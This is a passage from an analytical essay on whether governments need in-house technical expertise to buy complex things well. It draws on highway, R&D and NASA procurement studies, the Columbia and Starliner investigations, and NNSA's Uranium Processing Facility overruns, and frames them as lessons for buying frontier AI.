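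Road building is a little closer to the technical work that governments struggle to buy. For *Procurement and Infrastructure Costs* (2024), Liscow, Nober and Slattery surveyed road builders and transportation department employees across all 50 states and compared their answers with project costs. The department's own capacity and a lack of competition among contractors stood out as drivers of cost. In an earlier version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Procurement and infrastructure costs* (2023), costs per mile were almost 30 percent higher in states where staff quality was rated neutral than in states where it was rated better. This is only a correlation among 50 states that differ in many other ways, and respondents who had just been through an expensive project may have rated the staff more harshly.

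*State Capacity and Infrastructure Costs* (Liscow, Slattery and Nober, 2025), a later paper by the same three economists, provides stronger evidence from California. It links about 1,700 highway projects to the engineers who ran them and measures an engineer's quality by the part of their pay that job title and year don't explain. Projects cost 14 percent less under a project head at the 75th percentile of quality than under one at the 25th, a saving of $384,000 on the median project. Better construction supervisors reduced overruns, but they lowered the total cost only when the project head was good too. The plans and the winning bid settle most of the cost before construction starts.

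Pay is a rough measure of quality, since it may partly reward long service. The state also does not assign engineers at random. If it gave weaker engineers the harder roads, good engineers would look better than they are, though Liscow and colleagues think it gives the harder roads to the better engineers.

They therefore also looked at retirements. When an extra 1 percent of a district's engineers retired, the average cost of new projects there rose by 4.3 percent and the projects took almost 12 days longer. The effect on the median project's cost was smaller and not statistically significant, so a few very expensive projects may account for much of the increase. They estimate that an engineer one standard deviation better than another saves the state about $749,000 a year. Even a third of that saving would exceed the $154,000 that the average project head costs in salary and benefits.

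In the survey, 64 percent of state officials and 78 percent of contractors said that relying on consultants raised costs. In an interview with Statecraft, *What Is America's Infrastructure Cost Problem?*, Liscow says that a department with too few engineers attracts fewer bidders, manages contractors badly, and changes plans after work has begun, which is very expensive in construction. At one point Boston had five people managing the Green Line, a multibillion-dollar rail project. But Liscow doesn't think governments need to employ every kind of specialist. New York rarely digs subway tunnels, so it makes sense for the city to hire international firms that dig them all the time, as long as it keeps enough people to manage those firms.

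### Too much work for too few people

A government may have capable buyers and still give them more contracts than they can handle. US federal purchasing grew by nearly 75 percent between 2000 and 2005, while the procurement workforce stayed about the same size. Warren (2014), in *Contracting officer workload, incomplete contracting, and contractual terms*, studied 150,000 contracts from 85 procurement offices over 11 years. Warren looked at what happened when retirements suddenly increased the workload of the remaining contracting officers, who have authority to sign and end contracts.

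Warren found that busier procurement offices used competition and fixed prices less. Their contracts were more likely to be renegotiated and cost more. This fits the theory of incomplete contracts, since an officer in a hurry leaves more gaps for the parties to argue about later. Warren set out to measure the effect of workload, but some of the harm may have come from the knowledge lost when staff retired, since people who retire are often the ones who know the most.

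### When the government buys research

Two studies deal with research contracts, which are closer to AI. Both count patents, because prices and delays are poor measures of whether research has succeeded. Giuffrida and Raiteri (2022), in *Buyers' Workload and R&D Procurement Outcomes*, followed 1,970 contracts that the Air Force Research Laboratory awarded between 2005 and 2012. They used the fact that some employees stay past the point when they could retire, which leaves an office with more people than its managers planned for. One additional contracting officer raised the chance that a contract would lead to a patent by 2.5 percentage points, or 28 percent of the average chance.

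That is a startlingly large effect for a 3 percent increase in an office's contracting officers, and more than ten times the estimate from a simple comparison. The pattern behind the effect is more informative than its size. Extra workload did the most damage when time was short, and it hurt small and inexperienced firms but made no difference to the inventions of large, experienced ones. Giuffrida and Raiteri conclude that overworked officers write vaguer contracts and give suppliers poorer guidance, and that experienced suppliers can manage without that help.

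In *Buyers' role in innovation procurement*, Decarolis, de Rassenfosse and colleagues (2021) applied the method based on deaths to 1,750 federal research contracts, most of them military. They estimate that patents per contract fall by 32.3 percent when the share of younger, well-paid officials who die in the six months before an award rises by one percentage point. But that share averaged about 0.01 percent and was only 0.21 percent at the 99th percentile, which would imply about 8 percent fewer patents. The contracts produced only 221 patents in total, and the size of the estimate depends on how the authors handle the many contracts that produced none.

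Deaths in the six months after an award had no significant effect on the number of patents, although the resulting patents received fewer citations. The authors think officials find it hard to monitor research in progress, so losing a manager at that stage does less harm. Similarly, in the study of service contracts, deaths did more damage while officials were designing the contract than while the contractor was carrying it out.

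The 2021 study also comes closest in this literature to testing whether technical knowledge matters. Officials who run research purchases in the Army and the Air Force usually have technical as well as administrative knowledge, while most in the Navy do not. Staff deaths reduced innovation only in Army and Air Force contracts, which suggests that technical knowledge was valuable and hard to replace. Those two services also got twice as many patents per project as the Navy (0.16 against 0.08). Still, the services buy different things and are organized differently, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

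### Is freedom worth as much as knowledge?

Kelman's case for giving buyers more discretion has some experimental support. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, by Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat, reports an experiment with the government of Punjab, in Pakistan, and about 600 officials who bought ordinary supplies for public offices. Government auditors had to approve these purchases before they were paid for. The researchers randomly assigned officials to receive more authority, shifted from the auditors, bonuses for good value, both, or neither.

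Autonomy alone cut prices by about 9 percent with no loss of quality, while the bonuses had little effect on average. Autonomy helped most where the auditor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Because the researchers assigned the treatments at random, the experiment gives clearer evidence of causation than any of the studies of competence. Neither treatment taught the officials anything about the goods, so greater expertise cannot explain the lower prices.

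VoxDev's *Autonomy*, a summary of the experiment for a general audience, favors freedom to buy combined with rigorous audits afterwards. It warns, however, that more freedom might attract dishonest officials to the job, an effect the experiment could not measure because its subjects already held the job.

For stationery, buyers' freedom to act may well matter more than their knowledge, because the officials in Punjab already knew what paper should cost and the auditors were obstructing them. With harder purchases, the two seem to work together. In the study of US service contracts, Decarolis and colleagues found that competence improved results most when the contracts were complex and the rules left the buyer more discretion. Similarly, Best and colleagues found that a rule favoring domestic suppliers improved procurement in Russia only when ineffective officials applied it. Rules can compensate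 for a weak buyer's poor judgment, but they also keep capable buyers from using their skill. A government that hired excellent AI researchers and then made them wait months for permission to question a supplier would gain little from their expertise.

### From asphalt to AI

The finding that applies best to AI is that procurement staff matter more early in a project. Project heads mattered more than construction supervisors in California, and staff deaths did more damage before a contract was signed than after. So a government that wants to hire AI experts should have them in place before it writes the contract. Bringing them in after the work has gone wrong would probably not save much money.

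In California, the quality of engineers mattered more where fewer companies competed for the work, as Kettl's theory predicts. This finding also applies to frontier AI. The typical road contract attracts about three bidders, according to Liscow, and not many more companies sell frontier models.

These studies provide very little evidence about redirecting work, and some of their measures could mislead. Decarolis and Warren both treat renegotiation as a bad sign, which is reasonable for a cleaning contract. In a long research project, though, changing the plan may be the best thing a well-informed official does. An official who understood nothing and approved everything might never renegotiate, and so would score very well on this measure.

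Patents are a similarly limited measure, because they show that a supplier invented something but not that the government needed it. The finding that large, experienced firms invent just as much under an overworked buyer is therefore only partly reassuring. Frontier developers surely don't need a contracting officer's guidance to come up with new ideas, but a government might still need experts to get them to work on its problems instead of their own. Giuffrida and Raiteri also count a follow-on contract awarded without competition as a success, but a buyer could equally award one because it has become dependent on the firm.

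All of these studies compare buyers who know at least the basics of what they are buying. Even a mediocre highway engineer in California knows how a road is built and can test the finished road by driving on it. An agency with no AI specialists would be much further behind its supplier than any buyer in the data. Its first few experts could bring a much larger benefit than any found in these studies, or almost none if they cannot understand enough of the supplier's work to challenge it.

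## What investigations of NASA's contracting found

NASA, the US space agency, often buys things that nobody has built before, whereas a highway department buys roads much like the ones it bought last year. After a serious failure, investigators spend months finding out what the agency knew and who made the decisions. Their findings cover whether the buyer could redirect a contractor once work had begun, which the statistical studies mostly miss.

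### Apollo's engineers

In 1965, near the peak of the Apollo Moon program, NASA employed about 34,000 civil servants, while its contractors had about 377,000 people working on its projects, or eleven for every civil servant. NASA relied heavily on contractors, but its own engineers still built and tested hardware. At the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, they made several test versions of the first stage of the Saturn V rocket, and the first two that flew, before Boeing took over. Some of the people who checked Boeing's work had therefore done the same work themselves.

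This was the overlap Bell wanted, and it enabled NASA to challenge its contractors. In late 1965 Samuel Phillips, the general who directed the Apollo program, took a team to North American Aviation, which was building the Apollo capsule and the rocket's second stage. The team found both projects late and over budget, and Phillips demanded changes in how the company ran them.

NASA also overruled North American on technical questions. The company had proposed filling the capsule with a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen, as in ordinary air. NASA's engineers chose pure oxygen because the equipment would be lighter and simpler, and because a fault in the mixing could suffocate the crew. They also rejected a hatch with explosive bolts because such a hatch had blown open after an earlier flight, and the astronaut Gus Grissom had nearly drowned. In January 1967 a fire broke out in the oxygen-filled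 capsule during a test on the launch pad. Grissom and two other astronauts could not open the hatch in time and died.

NASA had sensible reasons for both decisions, and the people who made them understood the spacecraft well. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an informed principal always picks the project that is best for it, but engineers can be well informed and still be wrong. NASA's in-house expertise gave it control over the capsule's design but did not make every decision a good one.

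### The shuttle and its contractor

NASA's budget lost about 13 percent of its purchasing power between 1993 and 2002, while the agency was building the International Space Station. Officials looked for savings in the space shuttle program. In 1995 a review led by Christopher Kraft, NASA's first flight director, described the shuttle as mature and reliable and recommended having a single contractor run it. In October 1996 NASA handed most shuttle operations to United Space Alliance, a joint venture of Rockwell and Lockheed Martin, without a competition.

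NASA then moved from "oversight" (checking or directing a contractor's work) toward "insight" (watching the work, largely through data the contractor supplies). Its shuttle workforce fell from about 3,000 people in 1995 to about 1,800 in 1999. The Government Accountability Office warned in 2000 that NASA had too few qualified staff in several important areas and that its remaining staff showed signs of overwork and fatigue. By then NASA had stopped the cuts and begun hiring again.

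On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the front edge of the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) concluded that years of staff cuts and outsourcing had removed from NASA "the layers of experience and hands-on systems knowledge" that had once allowed it to oversee safety.

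The board's account of the flight shows how this can matter. While Columbia was in orbit, Boeing engineers estimated the damage with Crater, a computer model calibrated on debris hundreds of times smaller than the foam. The engineer who ran the model had used it only twice before. Crater predicted that the foam could have gone through the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, but the engineers discounted this because the model usually overestimated damage. Shuttle managers heard in a brief summary that there was no danger to the flight, and accepted this. A manager who knew the model would have asked what size of debris it was calibrated on.

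But some NASA engineers and a manager at United Space Alliance were worried, and they tried to get the military to photograph the wing in orbit. Senior shuttle managers stopped the requests, partly because these had not come through official channels. The engineers were expected to show that the wing was damaged before they could get the pictures that might have shown the damage. More experts of the same rank would not have helped much unless the managers had also listened to them.

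The board named many other causes, including compromises in the shuttle's original design, tight budgets, schedule pressure, and a habit of treating an experimental vehicle as routine and past success as proof of safety. With so many causes, nobody can say how much of the disaster came from lost expertise. The board recommended an engineering authority, independent of the shuttle program, to control the technical requirements and any exceptions to them.

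The explosion of the shuttle Challenger in January 1986, ten years before United Space Alliance took over, counts against the simplest version of the argument. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA's own rocket specialists challenged their evidence, and the company's managers gave in. The supplier's engineers were right, and a technically strong customer helped talk the company out of following their advice.

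### Starliner

After NASA retired the shuttle in 2011, it depended on Russia to carry astronauts to the space station. The shuttle's replacement, the Commercial Crew Program, gave companies much more responsibility than the shuttle contract had. They would design and own the spacecraft, and NASA would buy rides. In 2014 NASA signed fixed-price contracts with Boeing for $4.2 billion and SpaceX for $2.6 billion, according to *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, a June 2026 summary of an audit by the agency's inspector general. The contracts' combined value has since grown to more than $8 billion.

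Boeing's capsule, Starliner, had trouble on every flight. On an uncrewed test in December 2019, a clock error made it burn too much fuel and miss its planned orbit, and ten of the small thrusters that steer it failed. Three thrusters failed on a second uncrewed test in May 2022 (NASASpaceflight, 2026). NASA put astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams on the third flight, in June 2024. As they approached the space station, five thrusters shut down and the capsule temporarily lost full control of its movement. Controllers and crew revived four of them, and the capsule docked. It returned without a crew in September, and the astronauts came home the following March in a SpaceX capsule.

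NASA released an investigation report of more than 300 pages in February 2026. For their findings on the organization, the investigators drew on 66 interviews with people from senior managers to line engineers, according to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026). They identified three root causes: NASA's hands-off approach at the start of the program, weak systems engineering at Boeing, and a culture in which people wanted two successful providers badly enough to accept greater risk.

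Jared Isaacman, who had become NASA's administrator two months earlier, said that a "limited-touch" posture had left the agency without the knowledge of Starliner's systems that it needed to certify the capsule for astronauts. This lack of knowledge was partly deliberate, and NASA had also given up much of its ability to redirect the work before it knew whether changes were needed. According to a passage of the report that Zimmerman reproduces in *NASA on Starliner*, NASA's teams "were prohibited from providing feedback during key design phases" under the early agreements and could not insist that Boeing address comments they had already made.

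An airline passenger doesn't need to inspect the engines, because thousands of earlier flights and a regulator have already tested them. NASA was buying a seat in a vehicle that was still under development, and NASA also had to certify it as safe. The arrangement suited a service that NASA could judge by its results, but NASA had to decide before it knew the most important result, which was whether the crew survived.

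NASA had limited contractual rights to Boeing's data on failures in flight simulations, but NASA OIG found that the agency never used those rights and so never fully analyzed the failures. The auditors also found that NASA was overconfident in Boeing at first, because the company had long experience of spaceflight and was using parts that had flown before, so it accepted unrealistic launch schedules. This looks more like misplaced trust than an inability to understand the data, although the two are related, since officials who know little about a system have to rely more on the supplier's reputation.

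The most alarming flaw was in Starliner's propulsion system, which was supposed to be able to bring the capsule out of orbit after any two failures, but couldn't. The flaw had been there since early development, and no one identified it until shortly before the crewed flight, according to SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026). A better-informed NASA might have found it sooner. But Boeing, which designed the system and had every drawing, should have found it sooner too, so NASA's ignorance can't explain the whole failure.

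Boeing had not hidden the danger from the thrusters from NASA, either. Before the 2019 flight, tests had suggested that the thrusters might get hotter than their qualification allowed. NASA agreed to fly a crew without settling the question, and the investigators wrote that this decision mischaracterized how serious the risk was. Isaacman also complained that reviews of the two uncrewed flights had often stopped at the immediate cause of a fault or accepted the fault as unexplained. NASA could have learned from those flights, but it had too little engineering rigor, or too little time, to do so.

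### The cost of keeping two suppliers

NASA wanted two different spacecraft so that one could fly if the other was grounded. Kettl also advises a weak buyer to protect itself this way. But officials came to defend Boeing's place in the program. Witnesses told the investigators of a belief that the program's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. For 41 months of the five years before the crewed flight, the next launch was supposedly less than six months away, so the staff were preparing for it and had little time for a long investigation of the thrusters.

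The same pressure affected the debate over how to bring Wilmore and Williams home. The Space Review reports that some people felt NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Columbia's engineers had faced the same demand. Investigators heard about shouting in meetings, and about managers from Boeing and the program who presented data so optimistically that it seemed like lobbying. NASA engineers from outside the program felt shut out of important decisions. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the people with formal authority at NASA had come to share the agent's interest in having its project approved.

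Still, NASA made the right call. After testing thrusters on the ground at White Sands in New Mexico, it decided not to bring the crew home in Starliner. Another of the capsule's thrusters then failed on the way down. If the last backup for that direction of movement had also failed, anyone on board would have died. NASA could reject Starliner because SpaceX could bring the crew home instead. Without that alternative, the same engineers with the same doubts would have faced a much harder decision.

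Competition therefore helped NASA a great deal, but only once the agency was willing to go without one of the competitors. A government that supports a second AI developer to have a choice could face the same problem, because officials who have spent years keeping a company in the program may be reluctant to conclude that its product is unsafe.

### Did the contractor matter more than the buyer?

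SpaceX built its capsule, Dragon, under the same program for much less money. NASA certified it in 2020, and by June 2026 it had completed 12 crewed missions. Robert Zimmerman, a historian of spaceflight who favors private enterprise, argues that freedom can't have caused Starliner's problems because SpaceX had the same freedom. In his view, Boeing was simply a bad supplier, and NASA should stop buying from it rather than go back to managing every detail.

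The comparison is strong evidence against blaming the hands-off contract alone, because if limited supervision were enough to ruin a spacecraft, it should have ruined both. Boeing also had good financial reasons to get Starliner right, since the fixed price left it to absorb most of the extra costs. Those had passed $2 billion by 2025, according to *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). A better-informed customer would not have changed those incentives and might not have fixed a weak engineering organization.

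But NASA did not oversee the two companies in quite the same way. Boeing had worked with NASA for decades, while SpaceX was a relative newcomer. Steve Stich, the program's manager, admitted in July 2020 that NASA had tended to spend more time on SpaceX's newer approach and perhaps too little on Boeing's traditional one. SpaceX had also been flying cargo to the station since 2012 in an earlier version of Dragon, so NASA had years of flights to learn from. The overconfidence that the auditors later described was in Boeing. If NASA did examine SpaceX more closely, Dragon's success is partly evidence for the smart-buyer argument.

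NASA also shaped Dragon's design. One reader replied to Zimmerman by citing a 2019 interview with SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell. The reader said that NASA's certification requirements led SpaceX to give up landing on thrusters and use parachutes instead, and that NASA cut the seats from seven to four. The parachutes then delayed SpaceX by as much as 18 months, because both SpaceX and Boeing had relied on a NASA assumption from the Apollo years that underestimated the problem. A Dragon capsule also blew up on a test stand in April 2019. NASA had originally expected both spacecraft to be ready in 2017, so SpaceX was late too, but unlike Boeing it recovered from its failures.

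One success and one failure are weak evidence of how well this way of buying works. If the two results were independent and each company had a 50 percent chance of success, NASA would have had a 50 percent chance of getting exactly one working spacecraft. That chance would still have been about a third if each company's chance of success had been 80 percent, or only 20 percent, so NASA's experience is compatible with both a good system and a bad one.

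NASA was lucky in one respect, because it did not know which company would succeed. The official who chose the winners in 2014 rated Boeing's proposal the strongest on both technical merit and past performance. With money for only one contract, NASA might well have bought only Starliner. But buying two was also a sensible precaution, because NASA officials knew they could be wrong. It cost far less than learning enough to predict the winner would have, if anyone could have predicted it.

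The contractor probably mattered more than the buyer, in the sense that a better Boeing would have built a safe capsule even for NASA as it was in 2014. NASA's knowledge mattered because Boeing fell short of that standard. NASA seems to have assumed that such a large, experienced firm needed little watching, and officials might draw the same conclusion from Giuffrida and Raiteri's study of research contracts.

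### Failures, hindsight and the price of oversight

Investigators study the programs that went wrong, not the hands-off contracts that worked, so their reports can't show how often limited supervision leads to trouble. Close supervision can fail too. NASA owns much of the design of the Space Launch System, the rocket for its new Moon missions, and oversees its subcontractors more directly than it did Starliner's. The rocket carried astronauts safely around the Moon in 2026, but it first flew years late. In 2022 the inspector general estimated that each of the first four flights of the rocket and its capsule would cost $4.1 billion, about half the total value of the commercial crew contracts.

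Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. A program as complicated as Starliner produces many worrying test results, most of which lead to nothing. Once thrusters have failed in orbit, investigators can pick out the results that pointed to thrusters, and witnesses remember their doubts better than their confidence. NASA's failure to use its data rights is fairly strong evidence, because the contract gave it those rights and whether it used them is a matter of fact. The claim that more in-house engineers would have caught the problem is much weaker, since it describes something that did not happen.

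Isaacman wanted to reorganize the agency, which gave him a reason to stress the failures of earlier managers. He had also flown on Dragon twice as a private astronaut. But the investigators finished their work in November 2025, before he took office, and the inspector general reached similar conclusions about NASA's excessive trust in Boeing. The public version of the report leaves out many details of the capsule's technical faults, some at Boeing's request, so outsiders can check the findings about NASA's meetings more easily than those about the thrusters.

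### Rebuilding the engineering staff

On 6 February 2026, nearly two weeks before releasing the Starliner report, Isaacman ordered NASA to restore its "core competencies". In the order, which NASA Watch's *NASA Announces A New Directive* (2026) reprints in full, he blamed dependence on contractors for lost skills, greater risk and more than a billion dollars a year in overhead. He gave NASA's centers 30 days to propose which outsourced technical work and positions to bring in-house. Officials then had another month to plan the transfers, find faster ways to hire, and improve training.

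Isaacman told staff that contractors made up about 75 percent of the workforce. That is about three for every civil servant, compared with eleven in 1965, but the 1965 figure includes workers in company factories, while Isaacman was mostly describing people who work alongside NASA's own staff. During Apollo, NASA had more contractors for every civil servant and probably a more capable staff of its own, so the share of its work that an agency contracts out is a poor measure of its expertise.

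The order also tries to give NASA more control over what it buys by requiring new contracts to include a right to repair. That means access to the specifications, parts, software and documents NASA would need to operate, fix or make a component itself. On Starliner, NASA already had some rights to Boeing's simulator data and did not use them, so documents will help only if the agency also has engineers with the time and curiosity to read them.

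*Workforce Updates* (Isaacman 2026), the NASA administrator's May 2026 letter to staff, explained which of the agency's more than 40,000 contractors could move into the civil service. The best candidates do mission-critical work, have worked only for NASA for years, and expect to stay. The plan leaves out most information technology, cybersecurity and building maintenance work. Isaacman put the savings from early pilot projects alone at more than $100 million a year.

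Converting such people adds little new knowledge, since they already work on NASA's projects, but it lets NASA direct them without going through another company's managers and removes any worry about what that company would like them to say. NASA also planned to bring in specialists from industry and universities for fixed terms and to build a workshop at every center where staff could make prototypes. These measures fit Cohen and Levinthal's idea of absorptive capacity better than conversion does, because they would give NASA's employees practice in related work.

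The administration was rebuilding a workforce it had just reduced. About 4,000 civil servants, a fifth of the total, had left in 2025 under its deferred resignation program, according to Payload's *NASA to grow civil servant workforce under Isaacman*. Some would presumably have left anyway, but a program that pays people to resign tends to attract those who can easily find another job. NASA can convert a contractor's post to a civil service job within months, but replacing an engineer who has seen three spacecraft through testing takes decades.

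By the summer there were signs that NASA was moving contractor work to civil servants. In May the director of the Goddard Space Flight Center told staff about plans to bring mission-critical posts in-house at a West Virginia facility that checks NASA's software, in an email that NASA Watch published. In July NASA made Ray Williams, a contractor's test expert, a civil servant, according to SatNews' *NASA Converts Test Expert Ray Williams to Civil Servant* (2026). In August a group of new civil servants took the oath at the Ames Research Center. These steps are small compared with a contractor workforce of 40,000.

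Other changes worked against the plan. In *NASA rushed engineers out of their labs* (Eisner, 2026), NASA employees said they had lost equipment and staff they needed to build advanced spacecraft because of abrupt relocations over several months. The inspector general warned in June that staff shortages could still weaken NASA's supervision of the crew program, and recommended hiring for the skills the program needed most. The inspector general's office has since listed an audit of the move from contractors to civil servants as in progress.

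## Energy and defense programs run by contractors

By Isaacman's figures, NASA has about three contractors for every civil servant. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after American nuclear weapons, has about forty. Contractors employ some 70,000 people to run the agency's laboratories and factories, according to *National Nuclear Security Administration*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The agency itself had 1,991 employees at its peak, early in the 2025 fiscal year, and 236 fewer by March 2026.

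### The management and operating contract

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) relies on management and operating contracts. Under these contracts, the government owns a site that exists mainly for one of an agency's major programs and hires a company, university or partnership to run it. The operator employs nearly everyone who works there. The arrangement dates from the Second World War, when the Army needed physicists and industrial managers for the atomic bomb faster than it could hire them itself.

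GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2024) describes how federal staff set the strategy, manage budgets and contracts, and monitor the work from field offices at the sites. The federal staff is small by design, since contractors do the hands-on work, such as machining uranium. The contractors' 70,000 workers also include guards and electricians, whose work doesn't need to be checked by a federal engineer.

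But the size of NNSA's federal staff also reflects limits that had little to do with the work. A law capped it until the 2023 fiscal year. Even after Congress lifted the cap, the agency planned to ask for about 200 fewer positions than its own analysts had said it needed in 2020. It began hiring in 2024, but presidential directives stopped most of the hiring in 2025, while many employees, including nuclear engineers and contract specialists, retired or resigned. NNSA also has to compete with its own contractors for engineers, a problem Bell complained about in 1962.

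The Department of Energy passes more than 90 percent of its funding to contractors, and it lost more than 3,500 of its 15,705 federal employees in 2025, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2025). GAO (2026) reports that the office that cleans up old weapons sites spends about 95 percent of its $8 billion annual budget on contracts, which support over 25,000 contractor employees. GAO also found that the office's federal staff fell from 1,272 to 856 between fiscal years 2023 and 2025, although the office had calculated that it needed 1,515. The remaining cleanup could last until 2100 and cost $641 billion to $840 billion.

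### Thirty-six years on the high-risk list

Nuclear weapons production, one of Kettl's case studies, is very far from a competitive market. There is one customer, each plant has one operator, and secrecy keeps out most of the people who might complain. Kettl was writing soon after the Department of Energy lost control of Rocky Flats, a government-owned plant in Colorado that made the plutonium cores of warheads. In 1989 FBI agents raided the plant to look for environmental crimes. The department had been paying the plant's operator, Rockwell, performance bonuses. Rockwell pleaded guilty in 1992 and paid an $18.5 million fine.

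GAO put the department's contract management on its list of high-risk federal activities in 1990, and some version of the entry has remained there since. In 2013 GAO narrowed the entry to contracts and projects worth $750 million or more, because the smaller ones had improved, and judged that the department met three of the five criteria for leaving the list. At the next update, GAO found that the department met only one, commitment from its leaders. In its 2019 *Department of Energy's Contract and Project Management*, GAO credited NNSA with progress but said the cleanup office still had to understand the root causes of its problems. Both were still on the list in 2026.

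GAO found that the combined cost overrun on NNSA's major projects with approved budgets grew from $2.1 billion in 2023 to $4.8 billion in June 2025, and that their combined delay grew from 9 years to 30.

Being on the list doesn't show that the department lacks expertise, since a well-informed agency could also struggle with projects this difficult. The contrast between large and small projects is better evidence. NNSA told GAO in 2013 that every project it had finished in the previous three years whose budget it had set after 2006 came in within 10 percent of that budget. The agency could evidently manage an ordinary building under the same kind of contract.

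However, the department sometimes fails at routine tasks. Its inspector general found that NNSA was building a $90 million safety-reporting system without having set measures of success or criteria for deciding whether the software did what its users needed. Setting these takes some knowledge of the users' work but very little knowledge of software.

### A building too small for its equipment

The Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes the uranium parts of American warheads, some of them in a building from 1945. In 2004 NNSA decided to replace its old workshops with a single Uranium Processing Facility. The plant's operator, a partnership of Babcock & Wilcox and Bechtel known as B&W, managed the design and gave parts of it to four other companies. In the summer of 2012 B&W concluded that the equipment would not fit. The roof had to be 13 feet higher, which added $540 million to the cost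 and 13 months to the schedule, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2013).

B&W should have caught the error first. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2014) explains that the company used a computer model to track how much space each system took up, but nobody had properly integrated the different designers' inputs. B&W also had no formal process for dealing with technical concerns quickly and did not always tell NNSA about them promptly.

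NNSA should have caught it next, but its project office had the equivalent of nine full-time staff for a building that might cost $6.5 billion. The agency's review in January 2013 concluded that it had too few people for effective oversight. Project On Government Oversight's *No News on the Uranium Processing Facility May Be Good News* quotes another finding from the 2014 audit, that B&W had not always carried out the agency's directives "because NNSA did not always follow up". So the office sometimes knew enough to ask for a change but didn't make sure that B&W made it.

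Earlier analyses had listed the problem as a possible risk but put the likely cost at about $80 million, so officials did not rank it among the most serious risks.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body that advises on safety at weapons plants, had also raised concerns about NNSA's staffing in 2007. In a letter of April 2012, the Board (2012) said that NNSA's site office was still understaffed. The office's own analysis had found that it needed five more specialists in fields such as nuclear safety and quality assurance. In the meantime, people who were also managing the project were doing several of those jobs.

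Yet the board's experts did not mention the lack of space, though they wrote only a few months before B&W announced that the equipment would not fit. They were looking for dangers from earthquakes and fires, and their letter covers the building's structure, ventilation and fire protection in detail. NNSA's small staff had also read the contractor's safety report closely enough to return it with 110 important comments. Good reviewers can find what is wrong with a document, but several companies' designs can each be sound and still not fit together in one building. Someone has to combine the designs, and NNSA had delegated that job to B&W.

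The contract gave NNSA little power to punish the mistake. NNSA rated B&W's work on the project unsatisfactory for that year and withheld most or all of the performance fee. Officials told GAO that the company earned no fee for the project, while the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, says it lost $5 million out of a possible $5.7 million. Either way, the penalty was about 1 percent of the cost of the error, which NNSA covered from its own reserve.

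### From nine people to fifty

By January 2014 NNSA had expanded the project office from nine full-time positions to more than 50. B&W hired an engineer to combine the subcontractors' designs and began checking monthly how much space they used. NNSA officials told GAO that they could now oversee the design much more thoroughly. They had an interest in saying so, but some evidence supports the claim. The Los Alamos Study Group's *New Concerns Emerge Over UPF Design Work* reports that in March 2013 the federal head of the project wrote to B&W to complain about poor control of the design and numerous errors in documents the company had already approved.

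The larger office seemed to work for several years. NNSA redesigned the facility, and in December 2019 officials told GAO that it was on schedule and within its $6.5 billion budget. Five years later, according to GAO, NNSA had to raise the budget to $10.35 billion and delay full operations by eight years.

| Year of estimate | Cost | Expected start of operations |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | $0.6–1.1 billion | 2012 |
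| 2007 | $1.4–3.5 billion | 2018 |
| 2010 | $4.2–6.5 billion | 2022 |
| 2012 (reduced scope) | $4.2–6.5 billion | 2023 |
| 2019 (redesigned) | $6.5 billion | 2026 |
| 2024 | $10.35 billion | 2034 (full operations) |

The causes NNSA identified include poor work by the contractor, a shortage of workers, and late notice of cost overruns. NNSA had also complained about late notice in 2012, when it had nine people on the project. The pandemic and a sharp rise in prices also came between the two estimates, and a smaller office might have done even worse. But the fifty people NNSA hired because of the earlier overrun did not get it early warning of this one, which was several times larger.

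Most of the earlier growth in cost also had little to do with the roof. In 2013, GAO attributed it mainly to optimistic assumptions. NNSA had told B&W to base the price of the new building on that of a uranium warehouse next door, with 25 percent added for extra floors. But the new building would process and machine uranium, not just store it, and the warehouse itself ended up costing 64 percent more than its 2004 estimate. NNSA knew what both buildings were for and still accepted a poor comparison. More knowledge of construction would probably have helped.

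It would not have helped with the budget. In 2011 the Army Corps of Engineers estimated that the facility would cost $6.5 billion to $7.5 billion if money arrived as the builders needed it, but $10.3 billion to $11.6 billion if NNSA kept to its limit of $500 million a year. The limit would raise the cost because the project would have to pay its managers and engineers for 12 more years. The difference is about seven times the cost of the design error.

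### Half the staff for the same work

The Defense Department once had a great deal of its own technical knowledge. Its laboratories advised the officers who bought weapons, a role often described as being "smart buyers", according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Holding the Edge* (1989). The same study mentions growing concern that the laboratories were inefficient and duplicated industry's work. In 1986 a presidential commission led by David Packard, a founder of Hewlett-Packard, recommended reducing the number of acquisition staff while improving the system for managing them, according to the National Academies' *A Review of Selected Reports on Defense Acquisition and Management*.

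After the Cold War, Congress and the Pentagon cut the defense acquisition workforce much more deeply. The Defense Department's inspector general reported in 2000 that it had fallen from about 460,000 people to about 230,000 between 1991 and 1999. Over the same period, the value of purchases fell by only about 3 percent, and their number rose by about 12 percent. The workforce totals include clerks as well as engineers. Computers and government credit cards had made small purchases much quicker, but nothing comparable had made it easier to judge the design of a new armored vehicle.

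### Future Combat Systems

With fewer people of its own, the government began to hire contractors to manage other contractors. Such a contractor, called a lead systems integrator, designs a large system, chooses many of the suppliers and coordinates their work. The largest program of this kind, the Army's Future Combat Systems, was supposed to produce armored vehicles, drones, robots and sensors connected by one network.

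In 2002 the Army chose Boeing, working with the technology company SAIC, as the integrator. The companies would help turn the Army's ideas into detailed requirements, pick subcontractors, and make the parts work together. Army leaders thought the Army, with its separate offices for tanks, aircraft and radios, lacked the skills and flexibility to do this itself. The Army first used an other transaction agreement, which is largely exempt from ordinary procurement rules, but switched to a conventional contract after objections in the Senate.

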